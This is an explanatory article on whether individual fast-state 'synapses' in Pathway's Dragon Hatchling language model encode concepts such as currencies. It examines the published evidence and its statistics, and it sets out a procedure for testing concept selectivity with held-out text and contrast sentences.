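# Concept-selective synapses in language models: testing whether they are common, stable across random seeds and causally important

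## What a synapse is in the Dragon Hatchling language model

The Dragon Hatchling (BDH) is a language model architecture from the company Pathway. Pathway's researchers describe it as a network of neurons, which each hold one number, connected by synapses, whose strength changes while the model reads. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) reported that certain synapses strengthen whenever a particular concept comes up. Its main example is a synapse that responds to the names of currencies. Pathway's *What emerges in trained BDH models* (2026) makes the claim more general, stating that individual synapses encode "semantic concepts, not tokens".

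If that is right, we could find out what a model is keeping track of by looking up single numbers in its memory. To test whether one link between two neurons can stand for a concept, we first need to know which links the claim is about, because "synapse" can refer to two quite different things in such a model.

### Learned weights and fast state

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which in many models are words or parts of words. Pathway's translation models read single bytes, roughly single letters, so "pound" takes five tokens. After each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, usually millions of numbers, until the tokens that actually come next get high probabilities. After training, these parameters, called the learned weights, stay the same for every text the model reads.

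People often compare learned weights to synapses because a weight sets how strongly one unit drives another. Some networks also have a second set of links. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) compares these networks, which it calls fast weight programmers, with conventional recurrent networks. A conventional recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and carries a state, a vector with one number per unit, and its links stay fixed after training. In a fast weight programmer, the state is a matrix with one number for each pair of units, and each new input changes it. This matrix can serve as a set of synapses that vary over time and hold short-term memory.

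BDH belongs to this second family, and the reported concept synapses are entries of the fast state. An entry is zero when the model starts a text with an empty memory, and it changes as the model reads. Its value is therefore not stored in the file of trained parameters. On the Hugging Face discussion page for *The Dragon Hatchling*, a reply evidently from the authors makes the same division, saying that the work is mostly about the fast weights and that ordinary training sets the slow ones.

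### How each token changes the state

The state is BDH's form of attention, the operation that uses earlier text to process the current token. In a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, attention stores two vectors for every past token, a key and a value, so the store grows with the length of the text. For a new token, the model computes a third vector, the query, compares it with each stored key, and averages the values, giving most weight to those whose keys match best.

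Linear attention leaves out the softmax, the function that sharpens the match scores and makes them add up to one. A plain sum over past tokens remains, and a plain sum can be regrouped:

```
Σ value · (key · query)  =  ( Σ value · keyᵀ ) · query
```

Because the bracket on the right does not contain the query, the model can keep it as a running total of fixed size and discard the individual keys and values. Pathway's *From attention to synapses* (2026) derives BDH from this regrouping with two further choices. One vector serves as both key and query, and the values are as long as the keys, so the running total is a matrix with one row and one column per neuron. It therefore has one entry, called a synapse, for each ordered pair of neurons.

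Two activity vectors carry the computation, x and y. Each has one coordinate per neuron and no negative values. A token passes through several layers, which are rounds of the same computation, and y is what one layer hands to the next. Writing [t,l] for token t and layer l, and leaving out a normalisation step for the moment, the equations of Kosowski and colleagues are:

```
x[t,l] = x[t,l−1] + ReLU( D_x · E · y[t,l−1] )
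y[t,l] = ReLU( D_y · E · σ[t−1,l] · x[t,l] ) ⊙ x[t,l]
σ[t,l] = ( σ[t−1,l] + y[t,l−1] · x[t,l]ᵀ ) · U
```

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. E, D_x and D_y are learned weights. E compresses the activity of n neurons into d numbers, where d is much smaller than n, and D_x and D_y each expand d numbers back to n. The product D_x·E acts as a fixed table of connections from neurons in y to neurons in x, and the first line applies it to compute which neurons should become active next. Each layer adds this new activity to the previous layer's x, so a neuron that is active in x stays active there for the token's remaining layers.

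The second line is the read-out. Each neuron j that is active in x sends activity to neuron i in proportion to σ(i,j), the entry in row i and column j of the state. The result goes through the learned matrices E and D_y. The final multiplication by x works as a gate, so a neuron can be active in y only if it is already active in x. The read-out uses the state as it was after the previous token.

The third line is the write step, which defines the synapse. Each token adds y(i)·x(j) to σ(i,j). This is a version of the rule for learning in the brain that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, usually summed up as "neurons that fire together wire together". BDH's version has a direction, because neuron i must be active in y at one layer and neuron j in x at the next layer, during the same token. "Followed by" therefore refers to the order of the layers, not the order of words. The rule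 also doesn't require i to have caused j to fire. Kosowski and colleagues note that σ(i,j) grows from the timing alone, even where no learned connection leads from i to j.

In its simplest form, the matrix U shrinks every entry of the state σ a little at each token, so σ is a sum of past products in which recent tokens count for more. The code listing in the paper instead uses a rotation known as RoPE, which pairs neurons and rotates their entries into one another at a fixed rate. Under rotation, an entry can fall, go negative and recover without any new activity in the two neurons it connects. Kosowski and colleagues dropped the negative entries for this reason when they mapped the synapses of one trained model as a network. A plot of a single synapse over a long text should therefore show some change unrelated to the words.

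The order of the indices varies in the original sources. The paper's table of local rules swaps i and j in the read-out, and Pathway's later derivation uses row vectors, which transposes σ. In the matrix equations above, rows always correspond to y and columns to x.

### A three-neuron example

This example follows three neurons in one layer over four tokens. U is plain damping by a factor of 0.9 per token. Each vector lists the activity of neurons 1, 2 and 3 in order.

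| Token | y, layer before | x, this layer | Added to σ(1,2) | σ(1,2) after damping | σ(2,1) after damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 4 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2.46 | 0.81 |

At token 1, neuron 1 is active in y and neuron 2 in x, so σ(1,2) grows. At token 2, neuron 2 is silent, so the product is zero and σ(1,2) fades. At token 3, both neurons are active in x but only neuron 2 is active in y, so the reverse synapse σ(2,1) grows while σ(1,2) keeps fading. At token 4, neuron 1 is again active in y and neuron 2 in x, with neuron 2 more strongly active than before, and σ(1,2) increases sharply.

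If only neuron 2 is active in x at a fifth token, the read-out is 2.46 for neuron 1, 0.81 for neuron 2 and 0 for neuron 3. Activity in neuron 2 therefore retrieves neuron 1, which was active before it earlier in the text.

In the example, σ(1,2) stays well above zero at tokens 2 and 3, when nothing adds to it. A high value therefore means that the two neurons have been active together at some point in the text so far, while a jump in the value shows when this happened. Researchers testing a synapse have to specify whether they are measuring its value or its jumps.

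The diagonal entry σ(1,1) ends at 2.29, almost as high as σ(1,2). Under these equations, it has to grow whenever neuron 1 is active in y, because the gate requires that neuron to be active in x as well and x carries over to the next layer. A diagonal entry is in effect a record of one neuron, so a "currency synapse" found on the diagonal would be a currency neuron.

### Sizes, sparsity and what the model stores

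For a model of about 25 million parameters, Kosowski and colleagues recommend n = 32,768 neurons and d = 256, and in their scaling experiments a model of this size has 4 heads and 8 layers. Each head is a group of 8,192 neurons, and the model normalises each head's attention results separately. All layers share the same E, D_x and D_y, but each layer keeps its own state. The same pair of neurons therefore has eight synapses, one per layer, each with its own history, so identifying a synapse requires specifying the layer as well as the two neurons.

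| | Learned weights | Synaptic state σ | Compressed state ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | E, D_x, D_y | one entry per ordered pair of neurons | d numbers per neuron |
| Changes | only during training | at every token | at every token |
| Size | 25.2 million, shared by all layers | 1.07 billion per layer | 8.4 million per layer |
| Held in memory | yes | no | yes |

The model with the reported currency synapse was larger, at 49,152 neurons, which makes 2.4 billion entries per layer.

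Very few of these entries change at any one token, because most neurons are inactive most of the time. Kosowski and colleagues report that about 5% are active, giving this figure for y in one place and for x in another. Because of the gate, y never has more active neurons than x. The share also depends on the text. When a 65,536-neuron model read an unfamiliar eight-letter string repeatedly, between 4% and 7.5% of y in one layer was active while the string was new, and about 2.5% once it had become predictable. These low levels of activity arose without a training penalty to produce them.

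With 5% of neurons active in each vector, about 1,640 neurons in y pair with about 1,640 in x, so one token writes to 2.7 million of the 1.07 billion entries, or one in 400. This sparsity is the best reason to expect that a synapse might be more selective than a neuron. Suppose neuron i responds to money and sport, and neuron j to money and place names. Either neuron alone is ambiguous, but their product is large mainly where money comes up. Sparsity doesn't guarantee selectivity, though. If two neurons fired independently at these rates, their synapse would still be written to by chance about once every 400 bytes, or a few sentences of English, and the value would persist.

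A billion entries per layer is more than it is practical to store, and the version of the model that Pathway actually trains, BDH-GPU, never forms σ. It applies E first and keeps the product, ρ = Eσ. The equations become:

```
x[t,l] = x[t,l−1] + ReLU( D_x · LN( E · y[t,l−1] ) )
y[t,l] = ReLU( D_y · LN( ρ[t−1,l] · x[t,l] ) ) ⊙ x[t,l]
ρ[t,l] = ( ρ[t−1,l] + LN( E · y[t,l−1] ) · x[t,l]ᵀ ) · U
```

LN is LayerNorm, the normalisation left out earlier, which rescales a vector to mean zero and standard deviation one. In ρ, the 32,768 entries in a column of σ have become 256 numbers, so many different versions of σ would give the same ρ, and nobody can read a single synapse off the stored state. (For the same reason, nobody can change one synapse simply by overwriting one stored number.)

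To study synapses, Kosowski and colleagues rebuild σ from the activity of the neurons. They run the trained model on a text, record y and x at every token, and add up the products:

```
σ[t−1,l] = Σ over τ < t of  y[τ,l−1] · x[τ,l]ᵀ · U^(t−τ)
```

Calculating the value of a single synapse, σ(i,j), takes little compute. With plain damping, it requires two series of numbers, the activity of neuron i in y and of neuron j in x. With rotation, it also requires the activity of j's partner. The synapse's value therefore depends only on the joint history of these neurons, so any selectivity it shows comes from when they fire.

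The rebuilt σ is close but not identical to what BDH-GPU uses, because ρ = Eσ is exact only without LayerNorm. LayerNorm gives each token's stored value the same overall size, however strong y was at that token, while the rebuilt σ keeps the raw strengths. The code listing in the paper differs further, because its stored value also includes content from earlier layers and from the token itself, which no product of y and x describes. It also computes x afresh at each layer instead of adding to the previous layer's x. According to the reply on *The Dragon Hatchling*'s discussion page, the code on GitHub is another, faster variant, and all variants should lead to the same qualitative conclusions. That is plausible for scaling and sparsity, but it is an assumption for the value of a particular synapse, so any test results should be reported with the variant used.

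The paper also defines a general BDH in which a further matrix, G_s, determines which pairs of neurons have a synapse. In BDH-GPU every pair has one, so the candidates for concept synapses in a trained model are all n² pairs in every layer.

### What it would mean for a synapse to stand for a concept

*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as a property of the input that people can interpret and most would recognise. Mentioning a currency and being in French both qualify. A synapse is concept-selective if it takes reliably higher values when the concept is present than when it is absent. The strength of this claim depends on which texts without the concept are used for comparison. A synapse that takes higher values for dollars, bank loans and price lists responds to money in general, but it would look selective for currencies if the comparison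 texts were about the weather.

A monosemantic unit responds to one concept and to nothing else, which is a stronger condition than selectivity. Yan and colleagues give a formal version, in which the concepts divide all inputs into separate groups and a monosemantic neuron is active only for inputs from one group. Ordinary sentences do not divide up this way, since "the pound fell in London" mentions both a currency and a city. A synapse that holds its value through a paragraph will also overlap with whatever else the paragraph contains. Pathway calls its synapses monosemantic, meaning that each one consistently represents a single coherent concept. Showing that a synapse separates one set of sentences from another supports selectivity, but establishing monosemanticity would also require testing the synapse on a wide range of other material.

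The full claim involves four questions, which are best answered in order. The first is whether a given synapse is selective for a concept when tested against contrast texts close enough to that concept to make the comparison hard. Without a fixed criterion for selectivity, the later results would mean little.

The next question is how common such synapses are. A layer has more than a billion candidates, so a search is likely to turn up a few convincing examples in almost any model. A few examples are therefore not enough to show that the model generally stores concepts this way. Showing that requires measuring the share of synapses that pass the test, or the share of concepts that have such a synapse, and comparing it with what a search would find by chance.

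Testing stability means training models independently from different random seeds and checking whether a synapse with the same role appears in most of them. A random seed is the number that fixes a training run's starting weights and the order of its data. The synapse can be anywhere in each model, since neuron 1,204 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 1,204 in another. Kosowski and colleagues trained five models from different seeds but compared only the learned weights. Outsiders could train more models, at least at small scale. CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) documents a 25.3-million-parameter BDH model that its author trained on 100 million bytes of Polish in 10,000 steps. Its checklist for replicating Kosowski and colleagues' paper includes concept tests registered in advance, negative controls and several seeds.

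The last question is whether the synapse affects the model's output. Its value can follow a concept perfectly and still have no effect on what the model writes. Testing for an effect requires changing the value while the model runs and measuring how the output changes. The most common intervention of this kind is ablation, which removes the value by setting it to zero or to its average. If the currency synapse matters, ablating it should make the model worse at predicting text about currencies, and by more than ablating an ordinary synapse of similar size would.

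## The reported currency and country synapses

All the published evidence for concept synapses comes from one translation model. Kosowski and colleagues trained it on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings with sentence-by-sentence translations. The training text alternates between a sentence and its translation, with a short marker before each naming its language. Every pair combines English with Spanish, Portuguese or French, in either order. The model learned to predict this text, so it had to continue speeches in four languages as well as translate them.

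The model has 49,152 neurons, 4 heads and 8 layers. Its roughly 38 million learned weights make it small for a language model. Training covered 1.9 billion bytes, about one pass through the data, in stretches of 2,048 characters. The synaptic state carried over from each stretch to the next, so it usually already held information from earlier sentences.

### How the researchers found the synapses

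Kosowski and colleagues rebuilt σ for head 0 at layer 5. The model has 32 such matrices, one for each head in each layer. Each head has 12,288 neurons, so this matrix has about 151 million entries if both neurons of a synapse must belong to the same head. The researchers dropped the negative and very small entries, then counted each neuron's remaining connections. A few neurons had a great many and most had few, a pattern common in natural networks. This encouraged the researchers to look for individual synapses with a recognisable meaning.

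For a given concept, they compared sentences that contain it with sentences that don't, and searched σ for entries whose values separate the two groups. They named two of the synapses the "currency synapse" and the "country synapse", after concepts that come up often in parliamentary debates. Because the search starts from a concept and looks for a synapse to fit it, it can show that such a synapse exists but not what an ordinary synapse does.

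### The sample sentences

Five short passages illustrate the two synapses, with marks where a synapse's value changes by more than a small threshold. One is an English sentence about Belgium's prime minister, the yen, the Canadian dollar and the euro. The other four are versions of the sentence "The US Dollar has appreciated with respect to the British Pound". One starts in English and continues with a French translation, and the others start in French, Spanish or Portuguese and continue in English. Kosowski and colleagues report that the values change abruptly after words related to each concept, and that the same synapse responds in both French and English.

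The pound is the most informative example in these passages because "British Pound" and "livre sterling" have no word in common. "Dollar" has almost the same spelling in all four languages, so a synapse that responded only to a string of letters would also respond to its translations.

The translations provide weaker evidence than a comparison of the passages that start in different languages. By the time the model reaches a translation, the source sentence has already raised the synapse's value. Only a new jump would count as a response to the second language, and Kosowski and colleagues note that changes during the translation tend to be small.

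The English sentences also tend to mention currencies and countries together, as in "US Dollar" and "Japanese Yen", so a currency synapse and a country synapse would often jump within a word of each other. In a few cases they appear separately. Belgium is mentioned without a currency, the euro without a country, and the pound without a country name in the French, Spanish and Portuguese versions. These cases are enough for an illustration, but too few to establish that the two synapses track different things.

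Kosowski and colleagues also plot the activity of the neurons connected by the currency synapse during a translation. One neuron fires in y at layer 4, another fires in x at layer 5, and the synapse between them grows. Pathway adds that the synapse then holds its value for a long time, as a memory that the text is about the US dollar rather than the US as a country.

The update rule guarantees the first part of this for any synapse, so the plot shows where the currency signal comes from but adds little evidence that the signal is selective. Comparing the synapse with the two neurons would have been more informative. If the layer-4 neuron alone separated currency sentences as well as the synapse does, the discovery would be a currency neuron rather than a currency synapse.

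### The statistical test

Kosowski and colleagues ran a quantitative test only on the currency synapse. They used ChatGPT to write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that mention no currency. They compared the synapse's values in the two groups using a one-sided Mann–Whitney U test, which measures whether values tend to be higher in one group than in the other.

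Pairing every currency sentence with every politics sentence gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs. U is the number of pairs in which the currency sentence has the higher value, with ties counting as half. For example, if two currency sentences had values of 5 and 2, and two politics sentences had values of 3 and 1, the currency sentence would have the higher value in three of the four pairs, so U would be 3.

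Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the AUC, the chance that a random text with the concept gives a higher value than a random text without it. Kosowski and colleagues found U = 2,368:

```
AUC = 2368 / 2500 = 0.947
```

Guessing would give 0.5. With 50 sentences in each group, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.90 to 0.99, using a standard approximation. The reported p value is below 10⁻¹⁴, so if the synapse responded the same way to both groups, a difference at least this large would arise less than once in 100 trillion experiments.

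Kosowski and colleagues also give a rank-biserial correlation of 0.86. This measure is the share of pairs won minus the share lost, so it follows directly from U:

```
r = 2 × 2368 / 2500 − 1 = 0.894
```

The two published figures therefore disagree. Ties can't explain the gap, because a tie adds half a pair to U and nothing to either share, so the formula still holds. The p value provides some evidence about which figure is wrong. The table shows the p value each figure implies, using the normal approximation that statistical software generally applies to samples of this size and assuming no ties.

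| | If U = 2,368 is right | If r = 0.86 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs won, out of 2,500 | 2,368 | 2,325 |
| AUC | 0.947 | 0.930 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.894 | 0.86 |
| One-sided p value | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Only the first column is consistent with a p value below 10⁻¹⁴, so 0.86 is probably the error. The second column could also fit if dozens of sentences had exactly the same synapse value. There is no sign of a correction. In August 2026, CodeSOTA still described the paper as a first version from September 2025, and Pathway's explainer from the same month repeats the p value but not the correlation. The discrepancy matters little, since an AUC of 0.93 would also be high.

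The currency sentences may have lost 132 pairs because some of them produced no response, which would contradict Pathway's later statement that the synapse reacts to "all mentions of currencies". Five such sentences, tied at zero with all 50 politics sentences, would account for 125 of those pairs, since a tie counts as half a loss. The synapse may instead have responded to something in the politics sentences, which would mean that it is not strictly monosemantic. Three politics sentences that each scored higher than 44 currency sentences would account for exactly 132. We can't tell which happened without the individual values.

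A tiny p value also doesn't show what the synapse responds to. The comparison with politics sentences rules out a synapse that responds to European affairs in general, because those sentences match the subject of the training data and probably name plenty of countries. But a synapse that responds to money in general, or to numbers, could still pass the test.

Kosowski and colleagues present the test as confirming synapses they had already found, which suggests the 100 sentences were new. If so, the p value needs no correction for the number of synapses they searched.

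### What the researchers did not report

The paper leaves out several results that the wider claim depends on:

- **The country synapse.** Kosowski and colleagues report no statistical test of it, so the evidence is the five sample passages.
- **The size of the search.** They don't give the number of synapses they searched or the number that passed.
- **Other concepts.** Currencies and countries are the only two they describe.
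- **Other random seeds.** The synapses come from one trained model, and the paper's five-seed experiment used a different, smaller one.
- **Interventions.** They did not change or remove either synapse to see whether the translation suffered.
- **The measurement itself.** A synapse has a value after every byte, and they don't explain whether a sentence's score is its final, highest or average value, or whether each sentence started with an empty memory.

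The appendix on this experiment describes how the model was trained but doesn't include the sentences used for the search or the test, so other researchers could repeat the general procedure but not the same measurement.

### The case for taking the result seriously

Despite these gaps, the result is strong for a single number inside a small model. One entry of σ ranked about 95% of the pairs correctly, on test sentences that Kosowski and colleagues did not write themselves. The model also read bytes rather than words, so it had to learn that p-o-u-n-d forms a unit before it could learn that the unit names a currency.

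The agreement across languages makes a purely superficial explanation less likely. A synapse that responds to both "British Pound" and "livre sterling" must draw on something the two phrases share, which is mostly their meaning. The training task encourages the model to represent this meaning, since it has to produce one phrase from the other. However, such a synapse might stand for a translation equivalence learned separately for each currency. The 50 test sentences are some evidence against this if they cover a range of European currencies.

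The model's activity was also sparse without a training penalty to make it so, a claim that CodeSOTA says the paper supports. In other language models, researchers often look for concepts by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the model's activity with a small number of active features. If BDH's synapses correspond to concepts, researchers could skip that step and avoid the errors it introduces. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches, though. CodeSOTA notes that the paper offers "compelling probes" but no benchmark against sparse autoencoders.

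Kosowski and colleagues also explain why selectivity would be expected, saying that it "stems directly" from the sparse activity of the neurons. They add a theoretical reason to expect neurons with clear meanings. Because activity in BDH is never negative, they interpret an activity vector as a mixture of concepts, in which each concept adds something and none can cancel another. They describe this as an assumption they are inclined to make about language and reasoning.

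The assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't imply that concept synapses exist. A concept could be a pattern of 50 neurons, each of which also takes part in other patterns. Activity would still be sparse and non-negative, but a typical synapse would have no simple meaning. The mechanism therefore makes selective synapses plausible, but how selective they are has to be measured.

### From "a few synapses" to a general claim

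The claim is stronger in the paper's abstract than in its body. In the body, Kosowski and colleagues write that they identified "a few synapses" that become active at recognisable concepts. In the abstract, they say they confirm that specific synapses strengthen "whenever BDH hears or reasons about a specific concept", and that they demonstrate monosemanticity even in models with fewer than 100 million parameters. An AUC of 0.947 does not justify "whenever", and the experiment does not separate reasoning about a currency from reading its name.

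Later in the paper, Kosowski and colleagues describe joining two translation models by placing their neurons side by side. The combined model could still translate from Spanish, French and Portuguese into English, which they connect to the separation of concepts that the synapses are supposed to show. However, it mixed the three languages when translating from English.

By August 2026, Pathway had extended the claim to individual synapses in general. In its explainer, it calls their monosemanticity "statistically verified" and cites the p value from the original test, but reports no new measurements of synapses. That test covered one synapse and one concept, so its p value can't verify a claim about synapses in general. Pathway also suggests that users could monitor synapse values in real time to diagnose unexpected behaviour and intervene when a model goes wrong. That would require synapses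 for many concepts and evidence that they affect the output.

Other accounts have repeated the stronger version. The Decoder's *a new language model design draws inspiration* reported that some synapses "lit up almost exclusively" for currencies or country names, although Kosowski and colleagues published no figure for countries. The *BDH Sparse Brain Visualizer*, a project from a hackathon that Pathway ran with the Indian university IIT Ropar, goes further and states, without a supporting measurement, that the word "London" triggers both synapses.

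### Attempts to reproduce the result

No public project appears to have reproduced the currency or country synapse, or tested the effect of removing either one. Kosowski and colleagues apparently wrote, in a reply on the paper's discussion page, that they planned to publish Jupyter notebooks, which combine code with its results, for the synapse experiments. In September 2026, the front page of the official code repository, Pathway's *BDH (Dragon Hatchling)*, listed a script for training on a toy dataset, but neither the notebooks nor a downloadable copy of the translation model.

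The hackathon projects are mostly demonstrations. A second entry, *Post-Transformer Hackathon*, lets visitors type a word and watch neurons light up. Its colour key assigns currencies and numbers to neurons 26–40 and places to neurons 41–55. Nothing in BDH's training would arrange its neurons in consecutive blocks by topic, so the display illustrates the idea but is not evidence for it.

Some independent projects have examined trained BDH models, but they looked at neurons and learned weights. In *The Dragon Hatchling (BDH)*, the programmer krychu trained a version with more than 8,000 neurons to find paths across a board with obstacles. The learned connections formed hubs, as Kosowski and colleagues had reported. About 3–5% of neurons were active in y, but about 20% in x. If a language model had the same proportions and its neurons fired independently, a synapse would be written to by chance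 about once every 100 tokens, four times as often as when 5% are active in both. Sparsity would then protect less against accidental associations than the paper's figure suggests.

Another pathfinding project, *BDH Neural Pathfinding*, includes a probe that labels neurons by the type of square they respond to, such as a wall or the start. This is a kind of concept test, but it examines neurons rather than synapses and involves no language.

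Software Wrighter Lab's *Small Models (4/6)* (2026) describes a modified BDH trained on Shakespeare, with tools for inspecting its neurons. It gives examples, such as a neuron for emotional words, but no contrast set or measure of selectivity. The training command sets sparsity to 80%, so the model can't be used to test whether sparsity would have emerged without that setting.

At least two independent language models have about 25 million parameters. In *BDH Nepali*, akarki15 reports the prediction error of a model trained on Nepali news with a context of only 128 bytes. A Devanagari character takes three bytes, so the context holds about 40 characters, which is shorter than many sentences.

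The Polish model documented in CodeSOTA's *BDH-25M-PL training baseline* (2026) is a better candidate for a test. Its prediction error on unseen text fell from 5.6 to 1.41 during training, and it produces plausible Polish sentences. The report covers a run with a single random seed, uses prediction error as its only benchmark, and does not examine any synapses.

The trained weights of SlayerLab's *BDH-25M-PL* are public, so anyone could run the model on Polish sentences, rebuild σ from its activity and search for a currency synapse. The word *złoty* would be a difficult test, because it is the name of the currency and also means "golden". Finding a currency synapse would show that such synapses are not peculiar to Pathway's translation model. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because SlayerLab considers its model undertrained at 100 million bytes, and Pathway's model was trained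 on 19 times as much text.

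## Testing whether one synapse responds to a concept

A search for concept synapses produces one candidate pair of neurons, i and j, in one layer of one trained model. This establishes only that σ(i,j) separates the texts used in the search. Before calling the pair a currency synapse, the tester needs to try it on new texts and difficult comparison sentences, and to compare its scores with those of simpler signals, such as each neuron on its own.

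### The procedure

1. Define the concept in writing before looking at any synapse values. A definition for currencies might be "the text names a unit of official money". It should settle awkward cases in advance, such as "the single currency", the old French franc, and sentences about paying for something that name no unit.
2. Collect natural text and label it by this definition. For Pathway's translation model, suitable text would be parliamentary speeches from outside the training data. Most currency mentions there are probably of the euro, so the collection needs extra sentences about other currencies. Otherwise a euro synapse could pass as a currency synapse.
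3. Split the text into a search half and a test half. Each speech should stay in one half together with its translations, so that no test sentence has a near copy in the search half. Keeping one or two currencies out of the search half altogether makes the test stricter.
4. Choose the synapse using the search half only, and fix the rule that will turn its values into a score.
5. Run the model on each text in the test half, starting with an empty memory. Record the activity of the neurons and rebuild σ(i,j) after every token, which for Pathway's model means after every byte.
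6. Give each text one score by the chosen rule and calculate the AUC.

The split follows the general rule in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) that the data used to evaluate an explanation should be separate from the data that suggested it. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the same design to 500 concepts. Its method divides a language model's activation space into regions and uses training texts to pick one region as the detector for each concept. It then scores only that region on held-out texts, reaching an average AUC of 0.937.

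The scoring rule matters because a synapse's final value depends on how long ago the text mentioned the currency, while its highest value tends to be greater in long texts, which give it more chances to rise. To remove this effect of length, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, cut all texts into pieces of 64 tokens and take the highest activity in each piece.

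For a BDH synapse, a good first score is the largest single write, y(i)·x(j), because earlier text and rotation don't affect it directly. A second test can use the accumulated value. In both tests, the scored text has to extend a few bytes past the currency word. A model that reads bytes can't recognise "pound" before the "d", or tell "euro" from the beginning of "European" until it reads the next byte.

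### Building the contrast set

Each sentence in the contrast set should test a particular rival explanation. For a supposed currency synapse, the set could include:

| What the synapse may respond to instead | Contrast sentence |
|---|---|
| Numbers | The committee approved 340 of the 512 amendments. |
| Economics in general | Unemployment fell while industrial output kept growing. |
| Capitalised names | Mrs Jensen met the Danish delegation in Strasbourg. |
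| Particular word pieces | European farmers use several compound fertilisers. |
| Sentence length | A sentence about fishing quotas with as many bytes as the currency sentence |
| The word in any sense | Each crate holds a pound of cherries. |
| Money in general | She emptied her purse to pay for the taxi. |

The fertiliser sentence contains the letter strings "Euro" and "pound" but doesn't mention a currency. The taxi sentence implies money without naming a unit, so under the definition above it belongs in the contrast set. A synapse that responds to it represents something broader than currencies. If the tester had defined the concept as "the text involves money", the taxi sentence would be a useful positive example, because no familiar currency word could explain a response to it.

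In *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) describe a way to produce such sentences in bulk. They ask a language model for phrases related to the concept, keep those with more than one meaning, and pick out the meanings a detector should not respond to. The language model then writes texts that use the phrases in those senses. For currencies, this would yield "pound" as a weight or a verb, "mark" as a school grade and "crown" as something a king wears.

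Another option is to rewrite a passage so that it no longer contains the concept. *PoolBench* (2026) does this for concepts that depend on specific marker words, by removing or replacing those words. For example, "Sterling fell by 3% in March" could become "Rainfall fell by 3% in March", which keeps the number, the date and most of the sentence. Such pairs control for several rival explanations at once, but a synapse could still respond differently to the two passages because it responds to finance in general.

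The choice of contrast texts can change a result considerably. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) tested detection methods on ten AxBench concepts, first with all the contrast texts and then with only the harder ones, which cover related topics but avoid the concept. With all the texts, two of the methods had similar AUCs: 0.877 for an activation oracle and 0.892 for HARP. With only the harder texts, the activation oracle's AUC fell to 0.756 and HARP's to 0.856.

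A single AUC over a mixed contrast set can hide a failure of this kind, because it is an average over the contrast sentences. Suppose that 90% of them are easy, with an AUC of 0.98, while the remaining 10% use "pound" as a weight and the AUC against them is only 0.60:

```
0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.942
```

The overall AUC looks excellent even though the synapse can barely distinguish money from weight. Kosowski and colleagues' original test could not have detected this problem because it compared 50 sentences about currency with 50 about politics. A tester should therefore report a separate AUC for each rival concept.

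A reasonable criterion, fixed in advance, would require the lower end of the AUC's 95% confidence interval to exceed 0.8 for every rival. With 50 sentences on each side, an observed AUC of 0.90 has an interval of roughly 0.84 to 0.96 and would pass. The 0.8 threshold is a matter of judgement, but using it for every candidate makes later counts comparable.

### Separating a concept from its words

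On ordinary text, a synapse that responds to the concept of currency behaves almost identically to one that responds only to a few familiar currency words. Their responses differ when one of those words appears but doesn't refer to a currency, or when the text refers to a currency in other words. Programming languages are convenient for studying this difference because their grammar determines whether a word such as "break" is an instruction or part of a comment.

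*CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) separates responses to a concept from responses to its token in an eight-layer transformer trained on Python code. It covers 106 concepts and 63,800 code snippets. For each construct, such as a "break" statement, Wilam varied the rest of the code and looked for neurons that stayed active throughout. A second set of "checker" snippets contained the keyword without the construct, placing it inside a string, a comment, a longer name such as "breakdown_count", a dictionary key or printed text. Wilam then removed every neuron that the checker snippets also activated. The share of neurons remaining measures how much of the response is to the concept rather than the token.

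Wilam repeated the measurement on two larger models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, in *What, Where, and How* (2026). The table gives the concept-only share for Python in all three models.

| Kind of Python element | Small model, layer 5, strongly active neurons | Small model, layer 5, low threshold | Qwen, mean | DeepSeek, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained statements (break, import) | 62.5% | 30.4% | 31.4% | 14.4% |
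| Other keyword constructs (for, if) | 58.2% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 15.1% |
| Built-in names (print, len) | 0% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 6.0% |

The small model clearly has neurons that respond to a construct and not to its keyword alone. The number depends heavily on the threshold, and the 62.5% is only 10 of 16 neurons. In the larger models, most of the response to a construct also occurs with the bare keyword. The checker snippets may differ from the concept snippets in more than the keyword's role. The published checker snippets are single lines, whereas many of the concept snippets are inside functions or classes, so some "concept-only" neurons may respond to the surrounding code.

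Wilam addressed this weakness in *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), a study of the code model OpenCoder-1.5B. The study measures each neuron's activation at the keyword and aims to give both sets of snippets the same mix of surrounding constructs. The snippets were generated automatically, but the matching still failed for all eight constructs where it applied. The largest difference between the sets in the share of snippets containing a given neighbouring construct had a median of 0.37, above the planned limit of 0.15. People writing currency sentences by hand will probably do no better, so they should count the numbers, names and countries in each set before using it.

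The same study found that one response can depend on both the concept and the word. Python uses "for" both to start a loop and inside a compact expression that builds a list. Wilam took the 5% of neurons that responded most to each use and found that the two groups overlapped by about a quarter. That is more than the 5% expected by chance, so the word matters, but less than the 87% found by repeating the measurement with new snippets, so its role matters too. For a currency synapse, the equivalent result would be a large jump when "pound" means money and a smaller one when it means weight.

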